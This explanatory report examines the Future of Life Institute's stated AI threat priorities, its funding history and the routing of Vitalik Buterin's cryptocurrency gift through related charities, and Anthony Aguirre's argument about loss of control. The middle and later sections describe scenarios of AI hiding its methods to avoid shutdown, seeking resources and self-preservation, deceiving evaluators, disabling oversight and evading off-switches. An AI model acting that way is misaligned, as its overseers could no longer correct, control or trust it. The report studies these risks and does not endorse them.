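# The Future of Life Institute's AI threat priorities and its grants since the 2021 cryptocurrency gift

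## What is the Future of Life Institute, and which AI threats does it stress?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, above all artificial intelligence, and gives grants to others working on them. Five people founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its whole board in 2026. Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Tegmark is chair. In September 2026, Aguirre warned that unchecked AI development could lead to machines running civilization, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).

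Since 2021 FLI has relied mainly on one gift, cryptocurrency from the programmer Vitalik Buterin worth $665.8 million on the day he gave it. Having that much money lets FLI choose what to fund, so it is fair to ask whether its grants go to the dangers it talks about most. In public it stresses three: people losing control of AI, weapons that choose their own targets, and the use of AI to concentrate power among a few people.

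FLI's *About us* page lists AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology as things that could bring humanity "to its knees". FLI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives a narrower aim, "a human future", and singles out advanced AI as the technology to steer.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) divides its work into four kinds on its home page. Policy staff do research and press for laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. Communications staff make films, a podcast and advertising, and try to get the public involved. Grants fund outside people and organisations. Staff in the Futures program, which FLI introduced in January 2024, try to work out what a good outcome with advanced technology would look like and how to reach it. One of the program's first projects was the Windfall Trust, a plan for sharing out wealth that AI creates. Of the 38 people on FLI's staff list in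 mid-2026, 20 work on policy, six on communications and four on Futures. Another seven cover operations and grants, and only one of them has the title of grants manager.

### Size and grants before 2021

FLI had no paid staff in 2020. Volunteers had run the organisation from the start, and Krakovna coordinated them in the early days. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page that collects the yearly tax returns (Form 990) that US charities must publish, lists $468,809 of spending and $2.36 million of assets for 2020. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* show $46.2 million of spending in 2025, roughly a hundred times the 2020 figure. Buterin's gift was sixty times FLI's total spending from 2014 to 2020, which was about $11.1 million according to its tax returns.

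FLI's early tax returns probably leave out some spending. Its 2015 return lists $1.7 million in spending, but its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists $2.9 million. In the report, FLI also thanks the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants that the sponsoring charity then legally makes. Grants made through that fund would not appear on the tax return as FLI's own spending, which would explain the gap.

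Those grants are the best baseline for what FLI funded before it was rich. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and afterwards Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI put out a request for proposals, an open call on a topic the funder sets, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Musk's money covered $6 million of awards in this first wave. Open Philanthropy, a large US funder now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

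FLI chose 37 projects and has published different totals for their funding: $7.1 million in the annual report, "about $7 million" in the press release *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), and $6.5 million on the page for its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6.7 million.

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI strategy and policy. Most of the others went to university computer scientists, in sums below $350,000. Stuart Russell at Berkeley got $342,727 for work on giving machines human values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that studies the theory of safe AI, got $250,000. It planned, in part, to build simple models of a "corrigible" agent, one with no incentive to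 resist when its programmers try to correct its goals. Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked.

The grants on this list are spread unevenly across FLI's present concerns. Nearly all the technical work aimed to make AI systems reliable or keep them aligned with human wishes. Only one grant was about weapons. It gave $136,918, or 2% of the money, to Heather Roff's study of "meaningful human control" over them. The grants closest to the subject of concentration of power were two on jobs and the AI economy, worth $145,318 together, and they were only loosely related to it.

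Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives a guarded assessment of what the money achieved. By FLI's count, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy's program officer thought four projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine others promising, though he had not studied them in depth. Many budgets came to only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some researchers were describing work they would have done anyway as safety research. For the same reason, the titles of a funder's grants, including FLI's later ones, may not be a reliable guide to its priorities.

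FLI made a second round of ten grants in 2018, on the safety of artificial general intelligence. It had also planned a campaign for 2016, costing about $100,000, to persuade universities and cities not to invest in makers of nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy doubted that the campaign would change much but still gave FLI $100,000 for its general work.

### Three threats

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. FLI's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a scenario in which a system told to maximise a company's profits uses drastic methods that nobody predicted. If the system also learns that its managers would shut it down for using these methods, it has a reason to hide them.

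An **autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. FLI dramatised the idea in the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. The film has had over 100 million views across channels, according to FLI's *Our history*.

**Power concentration** is the gathering of economic, political or informational power by a few people or organizations through AI. For example, a handful of companies might own the AI systems that do most of the work. Their competitors would fail, and whole populations would depend on firms that owe them nothing and have more influence than their elected governments.

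The threats differ in who holds power afterwards. If people lose control of AI, no human holds power. If power concentrates, some humans hold far more than before, and the AI may be working exactly as they want. With autonomous weapons, it depends on who gets them, which could be a national army or a small terrorist group.

This distinction matters to a grantmaker because research on making AI follow its operators' instructions can reduce the risk of losing control, but does nothing to restrain an operator who wants to rule and might even help them. An autonomous weapon can do both kinds of harm, by mistaking its target or by killing the person its owner wanted dead. FLI also fears that people could lose control without any malfunction, by gradually handing over so much labour and decision-making that they are no longer really in charge.

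The threats also differ in timing. Autonomous weapons are already on sale, and since February 2024 FLI has kept a public database of them. Power can concentrate gradually, and FLI regards the manipulation of public debate through social media as an early case. The extreme form of loss of control depends on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet, but FLI expects that it could take over quickly once it existed.

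These threats all overlap. A military could lose control of a system that it built to kill, which is another of FLI's scenarios. A ruler with enough autonomous weapons would depend less on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. And an AI that could run much of the economy for its owners could perhaps run it without them. A grant for the study of military AI might therefore belong under any of the three headings, so sorting FLI's spending by threat requires some judgment.

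### The position of May 2024

FLI set out its views most fully in FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024), which has four parts.

The part on **extreme risk** is the broadest. FLI opposes AI that poses large-scale danger, which it divides into societal, physical and existential risks. The societal risks include political chaos and "epistemic collapse", a breakdown in people's shared ability to tell what is true. The physical risks include biological, nuclear and cyber catastrophe, and the existential risks include loss of control. FLI proposes licensing, audits, official oversight and legal liability for AI companies, along with more money for technical safety research.

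FLI's concern about **power concentration** is that too much power could go to governments that use AI for surveillance and social control, giant companies with near-monopolies, or AI systems themselves. Because it includes AI systems, this category partly overlaps with loss of control. FLI wants democratic decisions and markets with many competitors, and it mentions a new grant program of up to $5 million on the subject.

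The third part concerns **pausing advanced AI**. FLI supports a pause on frontier experiments, meaning the training of the most capable new models. It argues that each training run is an experiment because developers cannot predict what the next generation of systems will be able to do. FLI also supports a moratorium on superintelligence that would last at least 15 years and would not end until developers can offer safety guarantees in proportion to the danger and there has been a worldwide process of deliberation and consent. These conditions are very demanding, and FLI does not explain how anyone would establish that the world had consented.

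The last part, on **human empowerment**, explains why FLI thinks a moratorium would sacrifice little. FLI argues that most of what people want from AI, such as medical advances and personal tutoring, does not require superintelligence, and that developers should build systems for particular problems. If the largest benefits turn out to need the general systems that FLI wants to stop, a moratorium would sacrifice far more than FLI assumes.

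Autonomous weapons have no part of their own and appear in a single bullet point on public education, next to AI in nuclear command and chemical or biological attacks. The three threats are therefore ones FLI emphasizes across its public work, not a complete or official list. The case for including autonomous weapons rests on FLI's 2015 open letter, *Slaughterbots* in 2017, a 2018 pledge and a dedicated campaign that began in 2020.

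### What counts as evidence of a priority

Statements are the easiest evidence of FLI's priorities to find, but also the weakest, because adding another danger to a list takes almost no effort. A campaign is better evidence because it takes work and uses public attention that FLI could have directed elsewhere. Staff effort is harder to see from outside, though job titles help a little. FLI employs a Head of Military AI Governance and an AI and National Security Lead. Nobody has power concentration in their title, but the person who does outreach to labour organisations may well work on it for a good part of the week.

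Spending is the most exact measure of which threats FLI stresses, but FLI does not publish its spending by threat. Its *Finances* page breaks down 2025 spending only by type, including $26.7 million for grants, $5.8 million for media and outreach, and $5.0 million for personnel. To work out the spending on each threat, a reader has to go through the grants one at a time and judge what each was for.

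Even then, the threats FLI stresses and the threats it funds can differ for legitimate reasons. Some work costs little. FLI's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons had over 22,000 signatures by the end of the year, and was surely a bigger effort on the subject than the one grant of $136,918. FLI's accounts record lobbying by its own staff as payroll, not as a grant. A field may have few organisations able to use a large sum, or other funders may already be paying for it. Accounting can also distort the comparison, because FLI generally records a grant when it makes an unconditional promise, so the grant for a project of several years can appear in a single year's accounts.

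Grants also reflect donors' wishes, which is the main reason to be cautious about the 2015 baseline. Musk gave his money for research and required FLI to spread it evenly over three years. FLI could not have spent it on a weapons campaign even if it had thought that was a better use. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, so FLI's choices since 2021 are much better evidence of what FLI itself wants to fund.

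## How did a gift of cryptocurrency become an endowment, and how independent is FLI?

Shiba Inu is a "memecoin", a cryptocurrency that started as a joke. Its makers sent Buterin an enormous number of coins without asking him. In May 2021 he gave half of what he had left to FLI. He also donated coins to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, according to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026). Selling so many coins could easily have crashed the price, and Buterin expected FLI to raise only $10 million to $25 million. He later estimated that it raised about $500 million.

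### What the coins were worth

FLI's figure for the gift, $665.8 million, is higher than Buterin's because it is the market value on the day the coins arrived. US charities record donated assets that way, and any later fall in price counts as a loss. FLI's tax return for 2021, which the website Intellispect reproduces, lists $665.9 million in non-cash gifts and $4.6 million in cash, or $670.5 million in all. FLI then lost $123.6 million on sales.

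That left about $542 million from the gift, 81% of its value on the first day. Adding the cash donations, $2.6 million of investment income and the $2.4 million FLI already had, then subtracting $16.1 million of spending, gives a total within $1.3 million of the $537.1 million that FLI held at the end of 2021. Buterin's figure of $500 million, which is 20 to 50 times what he had expected, is therefore a reasonable round number for what the coins sold for.

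FLI had four employees that year. In December it held $335.0 million in securities, $78.0 million in cash and savings, and $123.9 million in "other assets", which may have been mostly unsold cryptocurrency. It had also sent $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity that had managed a donor-advised fund for FLI's 2015 grants.

The size of the gift became widely known only in March 2024, when Politico published Bordelon (2024), *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*. FLI had valued the coins at €603 million in a European Union transparency filing the year before, but few people noticed. Ben Cumming, FLI's spokesman, confirmed the dollar figure to Politico. In its annual reports for 2022 and 2024, FLI called the gift "large" or "major" without giving the amount.

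Bordelon compared FLI's wealth with that of the Brookings Institution and the American Civil Liberties Union Foundation. But by then FLI held almost none of the money in its own accounts. It had ended 2023 with net assets of $1.2 million.

### Where the money went in 2022

FLI started 2022 with $537.1 million and finished it with $11.6 million. Nearly all of the fall came from $372.7 million of "grants to charitable organizations" and $150.8 million of investment losses, both listed in FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*. FLI spent $6.3 million on everything else that year.

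FLI's investment loss in 2022 was 28% of what it had in January. US shares fell by about a fifth that year and the main cryptocurrencies by more than half, so FLI probably still held a good deal of cryptocurrency when the year began.

FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) does not mention the $372.7 million. It lists spending of $4.4 million and income of about $10,000, with the endowment covering the difference. There is a case for leaving out transfers between related organisations, because the money has not yet reached any outside cause, but the report does not disclose that FLI had moved the endowment.

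US charities list their grants on Schedule I of their tax returns. Kindora, a website for people seeking grants, reproduces FLI's lists but misdates the 2022 transfers to 2025. The recipients' own returns confirm the 2022 date. The Lightcone Foundation reported receiving $162,587,667 that year, according to Siviq, and the Future of Life Foundation reported $25,025,000, according to Cause IQ. Grantable, another website for grant seekers, counts five FLI grants in 2022, and the other three can be inferred from its yearly totals.

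| Recipient of FLI's 2022 grants | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 | To establish the foundation |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 | To establish and fund the foundation |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 | To improve the "informational ecosystem" |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 | To launch Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity project |
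| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 | Fellowships in machine learning |
| Not on the list | about $180.9 million | Unknown |

Two organisations that FLI had just created received 98% of the listed money.

The missing $181 million is almost half of the year's grants. The websites may have dropped an entry, or FLI may have reported the money elsewhere on its return, since charities list foreign recipients on a different schedule. The best clue to where it went is Cumming's statement to Politico that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets, which he called a routine arrangement. Lightcone is one of those nonprofits, so the donor-advised fund may well have received most of the rest. If it received all $181 million, it got more than Lightcone did. No public filing confirms this, and the fund's share cannot be traced.

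Smaller payments to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation are easier to follow. FLI gave the foundation $10 million in 2021, and Lightcone gave it another $10 million in 2022. Lightcone set up a donor-advised fund there and says it "closely advises" on how the money is used. It later added $8.5 million and $2.25 million.

FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists grants worth at least $8.6 million under the heading "Amount Recommended", but FLI's tax return for 2023 lists only four grants, none of which matches any in the report. Payments from a donor-advised fund would explain the difference. The heading fits such a fund, and FLI's return would leave out the fund's grants, as it probably did in 2015.

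FLI's tax returns are therefore a poor guide to what it supports. The total for 2022 includes $187.6 million that only moved between related organisations, and the total for 2023 probably omits most of the outside groups that FLI chose to fund.

### How the money comes back

The Lightcone Foundation is a charity in Sparks, Nevada, that holds and invests money. It had no employees in 2022. FLI gave it $112.6 million in listed securities and about $50 million in cash. At the end of the year it had $147.7 million, made up of $129.5 million in listed securities, $11.6 million in stakes in privately held companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and a few small items.

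Since 2023 Lightcone has passed money back to FLI. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 record donated investments of $4.25 million and $21.05 million. Kindora lists grants from Lightcone to FLI of exactly those amounts, though it dates both to 2026. In 2025 Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million, and the auditors noted that a single donor had supplied 99% of FLI's revenue.

| Year | From Lightcone | All other donations | FLI's spending, including grants | FLI's net assets in December |
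|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | – | $21,898 | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The money's main route is from Buterin to FLI, then to Lightcone, and then back to FLI, which spends it on grants and its own campaigns. By the end of 2025, Lightcone had returned $70.5 million of the $169.1 million that FLI had given it. The $169.1 million includes a further $6.5 million that FLI sent in 2023, the same year that Lightcone returned $4.25 million.

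This arrangement explains why FLI's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives total income for the year as about $85,000, although FLI's accounts show $21.1 million in contributions. Without Lightcone's grant, the contributions come to $86,620. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page described the $85,000 more precisely, as income from "individual and new donors". FLI reasonably thinks of Lightcone's money as its own savings, but it is formally a donation from a separate charity.

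Buterin's gift has also funded grants that did not pass through FLI. In 2023 and 2024, Lightcone gave about $8.0 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which shares some costs with FLI.

### Who runs the related organisations

| Organisation | Role | FLI directors who serve as its directors or officers |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Campaigns and makes grants | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn, Krakovna |
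| Lightcone Foundation | Holds investments | Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn (2022) |
| Future of Life Foundation | Starts new organisations | Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark (2022) |
| Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors, Windfall Trust | Regional or specialised work | Aguirre (2025) |

In 2022, Lightcone's board consisted of every FLI board member except Krakovna. Aguirre sits on the boards of all the organisations in the table, so he was a director of both the donor and the recipient when Lightcone gave FLI $45.2 million in grants in 2025.

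Lightcone is legally a "supporting organisation", a charity that exists to help another charity, in this case the Future of Life Foundation. FLI now has the same status. Its tax return for 2024 gives its mission as supporting the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI had set up two years earlier.

The reason is probably tax law. A US charity that gets nearly all its money from one person may become a private foundation, which must pay out about 5% of its assets each year and faces heavy taxes if it lobbies. Lightcone's status exempts it from the payout rule. FLI lobbies Congress, so avoiding the tax on lobbying probably matters more to it.

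Bordelon reported that the Future of Life Foundation planned to start "three to five new organizations per year". According to the database Impala, FLI's $25 million makes up 32% of the foundation's recorded funding, which implies that about $53 million came from elsewhere. Impala's public page names only one other funder, which gave $100,000. Some of the rest could be Buterin's money, given through a donor-advised fund, but that is a guess.

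### How much is left?

Public filings allow an estimate for Lightcone but not for the whole endowment. Kindora lists Lightcone's total assets as $174.4 million, most likely at the end of 2024. Lightcone had given away $46.0 million over the previous two years, so it would have needed about $66 million in investment gains to reach that figure. This is plausible because US shares rose strongly in both years.

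Subtracting the $45.2 million that went to FLI in 2025 leaves about $129 million, not counting other grants or further gains. That would last about three years if FLI kept drawing money at the 2025 rate. This estimate is uncertain because Imperigo's *Nonprofits & Foundations in Sparks, NV* lists Lightcone at $78.7 million without giving a year or explaining what the number measures. The donor-advised fund is a larger unknown. It could hold more than Lightcone or be nearly empty, and FLI's long-term security depends heavily on how much it holds.

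FLI's website now refers to "funds functioning as an endowment", a term for money that a board has chosen to save. FLI's boards could legally decide to spend it all next year.

### Buterin's influence

FLI describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says on its *Finances* page that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. FLI's audited accounts for 2025 support the first claim, since they show no net assets with donor restrictions. Lightcone's 2022 return classes all of its assets as restricted, but Lightcone got its money from FLI, so the restrictions presumably came from FLI too.

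Better evidence of FLI's independence came in March 2026, when Buterin said he was no longer closely aligned with it, as *Vitalik Buterin Questions AI Strategy of Group He Funded* reported. A donor with real control would not have needed to complain in public, and one who gives unconditionally cannot demand the money back. FLI also had enough to pay for several years of work, so it had less reason to please him in the hope of another gift.

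### Money from AI companies and governments

FLI refuses donations from big technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples, though Musk was its first large donor. It also takes no money from governments. These rules protect FLI from pressure by such donors, and it gives up little by following them, since it can pay its bills without new donors.

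The rules cover donations, not FLI's investments. In 2022, Lightcone held most of its money in listed securities, which its tax return does not identify. If they include a broad fund of US shares, that fund would hold Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and the endowment would grow when AI companies did well. Many pension savers are in the same position, and this seems unlikely to change what FLI campaigns for.

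Tallinn's position is more awkward. He was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google's parent company, and Fortune (2020) traced his fear of superhuman AI to that experience. According to Bordelon, he has also invested in Anthropic, whose money FLI would refuse. Krakovna, another of FLI's five directors, has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

A stake in Anthropic could bias a director in either direction. A pause on frontier AI would hurt the company, which gives its investors a reason to oppose one of FLI's main demands, but licensing might help the company. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in Bordelon's article that licences and limits on open-source models could protect leading companies from smaller rivals. Cumming denied that FLI was pushing for rules that would benefit those companies, and said its efforts were modest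 compared with what big technology companies spend against regulation.

Tallinn's public statements do not suggest that he is protecting his investments. In November 2023 he said that the AI safety researchers he had supported for a decade would not have their work ready in time, and that he would concentrate on regulation and perhaps on hiring lobbyists. Someone mainly concerned with Anthropic's value would have little reason to say that. Still, FLI's AI Safety Index, first published in 2024, assesses the safety practices of six AI developers, including Anthropic. An independent panel of experts makes the assessments, which limits any director's influence over them.

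FLI has changed how it describes Tallinn's role. The earlier *Finances* page said that no donor except him influenced FLI's positions. The current page says that he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others, and that no other donor has any influence. It also describes a smaller role for the board. The directors used to decide policy positions with staff, but now staff develop the positions and the board checks that they fit FLI's mission.

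This is a reasonable answer to the worry that Tallinn has influence because he gave money. It is less convincing about his investments, because the page does not mention them or explain whether he recuses himself when FLI takes a position that would affect Anthropic.

### Outside checks on the board

Unlike most charities, FLI does not have to persuade donors every year that its work is useful. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million and received $36,821 from donors other than Lightcone. FLI says this freedom lets it pursue its mission "without compromise". It can criticise rich companies, make unpopular demands and commit to projects that take years. It can also continue for years with a strategy that no outside donor would fund.

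FLI's board is the main check on it, and the five directors are FLI's five founders. Lightcone disclosed in its 2022 return that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark have a family relationship. It counted only one of its four directors as independent that year. Largely the same people therefore decide how much Lightcone gives to FLI and how FLI spends it. Lightcone reported that its board monitored compliance with a conflict-of-interest policy and found no conflicts in 2022.

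The gift also changed what directors earn. FLI paid none of them in 2020. In 2022 it paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827, according to ProPublica. By 2024 a related organisation was paying Tegmark $457,840. FLI's accounts for 2025 show $470,826 in payroll costs for one director and $333,185 in consulting fees for another, without naming either. Aguirre runs FLI and would be on its payroll in any case, but no director represents outside donors or members who might question these sums.

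FLI must by law publish its tax returns, and Cumming told Politico that its legal status limits its spending on lobbying to $1 million a year. It spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023. Independent accountants audit its books and approved those for 2025 without reservation, though auditors check whether the numbers are right and don't judge whether the money was well spent. The donor-advised fund gets less scrutiny than FLI or Lightcone because it files no tax return of its own and its sponsor reports its grants together with those of every other donor.

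## What does FLI say about loss of control, and what has it funded against it?

In *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's president gives the fullest version of its argument about losing control of AI (Aguirre, 2025). He argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is smarter than people, acts on its own and can do almost any mental task. He describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with FLI's official position but not part of it. However, FLI's demands in 2026 follow the essay closely.

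### Why advanced AI might be hard to control

Aguirre starts with how developers make AI. Engineers write ordinary software as a list of instructions, but they train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it scores well on a task. Nobody can read those numbers and work out what the system will do next. Building a more capable AI, unlike building a better aeroplane, does not require a better understanding of how it works.

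Aguirre thinks the danger depends on three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them as well as an expert). A self-driving car is autonomous, GPT-4 was general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is intelligent. He thinks people can manage systems with one or two of these properties, and wants to keep developers from building systems that are strong in all three.

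Developers may not be able to keep the three properties separate. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system might easily become autonomous. He proposes designing systems to keep the properties separate, for example by training them to plan poorly or only answer questions. Since he wrote, the market has moved toward combining the properties. According to FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software flaws without human guidance. Mythos seems to have a good deal of all three properties.

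The next step in the argument is that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. It would have to obey people completely or care about what they want, and developers have no reliable way to make it do either. The profit-seeking system in FLI's scenario had a reason to hide its methods. Aguirre argues that a system with almost any goal would have similar reasons, because resources, secrecy and staying switched on would help it reach that goal.

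The obvious objection to fears about loss of control is that today's models mostly behave well. Aguirre agrees that the main training method, in which people rate a model's answers, works "surprisingly well". He thinks models are currently clever enough to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. He points to tests in which models deceived their evaluators or tried to disable oversight. Researchers designed many of those tests to provoke such behaviour, so they are better evidence that models can behave this way than that they often do.

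AI companies also propose using each generation of AI to help align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but what the company finally does for the fern depends on how much its managers care about ferns. The analogy holds only if each stage passes on instructions and not values, which is the point in dispute.

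His last step concerns superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. Roughly, it means that a controller needs as many options as the system it controls has ways to vary. He says the impossibility of people controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact".

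This claim is too strong. Ashby's law applies to regulating everything a system does, and someone who only wants to be able to turn it off needs far fewer options. Aguirre's plan includes remote off-switches for AI chips. He would probably answer that a superintelligence could evade any fixed rule, since he doubts that a company bylaw in the fern's favour would last long. That fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction that no theorem establishes. Aguirre also accepts that someone might be able to prove the safety of an AI with a different design.

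Aguirre argues that AI would not stay at human level for long, because competing companies would push it further and because it could improve itself. This is his reply to an objection he takes seriously, that human-level AI would be manageable even if all this is true of superintelligence, since the world already copes with many clever people. Self-improvement is therefore crucial to his argument, and by 2026 it had become FLI's main target.

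### Why racing makes it worse

Companies race because AI that replaces workers could capture part of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year. Governments race because they fear a rival's military advantage. Aguirre sees four ways this could end:

1. The racers agree to stop, or someone makes them.
2. One side wins and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
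4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Winning is hard because the leader would have to prevent every rival from catching up, and nuclear-armed rivals could see this coming and attack first. In the fourth case, nobody has time for the slow work that control requires. Competition also puts pressure on the people who use AI. For example, a general whose enemy lets AI make quick decisions will feel pressure to do the same, until approving its advice is a formality.

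Aguirre argues that neither the United States nor China can win a race to build the AI, because it would take power from whoever built it and concentrate that power in itself. This is his answer to the usual objection that if the United States stops, China will go ahead. He compares the situation to the Cold War, when the superpowers began agreeing to cut their arsenals after learning that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker.

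I find the comparison less reassuring than Aguirre does.

Both superpowers could study the effects of nuclear war before fighting one, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds it. A government that expects its own AI to obey still has a reason to race, so this reply would persuade only people who already accept that control would fail.

### The limits he proposes

Aguirre would limit computing power first, because governments can measure it. He proposes capping the total computing that goes into a system at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 operations per second. Roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the speed limit, and at that speed they would reach the total cap in about four months. As of March 2025, nobody had trained a system that large. The computing used for a large model would also count toward the total for any small model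 trained on its output, which closes an easy loophole.

Enforcement would rely on the supply chain. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular permission to keep working, and regulators could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signals.

For systems under the cap, Aguirre proposes rules that depend on the three properties:

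| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any system over either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

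A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence.

Better algorithms are the main problem for the caps. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall about a hundredfold in five years to block the same capabilities. He accepts that caps will weaken, but suggests that an international agency could lower them. He says the plan would at least allow time to develop rules based on what systems can do.

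He also accepts that stopping would delay some cures, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that much useful science fits easily under the caps, since AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and that people can still build more powerful AI later if it proves safe. People who die waiting for a treatment would not benefit from AI built later, so the argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

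### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

FLI published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the letter, FLI asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk.

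No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments did start to take more interest. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and a US executive order that autumn required developers to report their largest training runs, though the next administration rescinded it. The letter probably helped make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have drawn politicians' attention anyway.

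In October 2025 FLI organised a much shorter statement. FLI says the signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) that they included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, according to FLI.

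The 2023 letter would have let labs resume after a deadline, whereas the 2025 statement's prohibition would last until its conditions were met, and could last forever if they never were. The statement also covers less than the letter, since companies could still build anything short of superintelligence. Like FLI's 2024 proposal for a moratorium, it does not specify who would judge whether the conditions have been met.

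Some companies moved towards FLI's position in 2026, at least in words. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company has offered to pause first, and FLI points out that these offers apply only if rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

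FLI's demands became more specific that September, during the UN General Assembly. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country for four things:

- licences that require companies to guarantee that a system is controllable before they develop it and again before they release it
- liability for AI companies, including criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
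- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked countries to press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself or building its own successors) "until the research to make it safe has been done". He also wanted more investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, had just declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

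In November, Tegmark and Aguirre signed a statement against Anthropic, according to FLI's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies on self-improvement. FLI cited Anthropic's filing for its stock market launch, which disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. FLI also claimed that experts agree the race to self-improvement will rapidly create uncontrollable systems, but it cited no survey of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that companies should pursue self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". FLI took this as evidence of hypocrisy, but it could also mean that he wants every company to slow down together.

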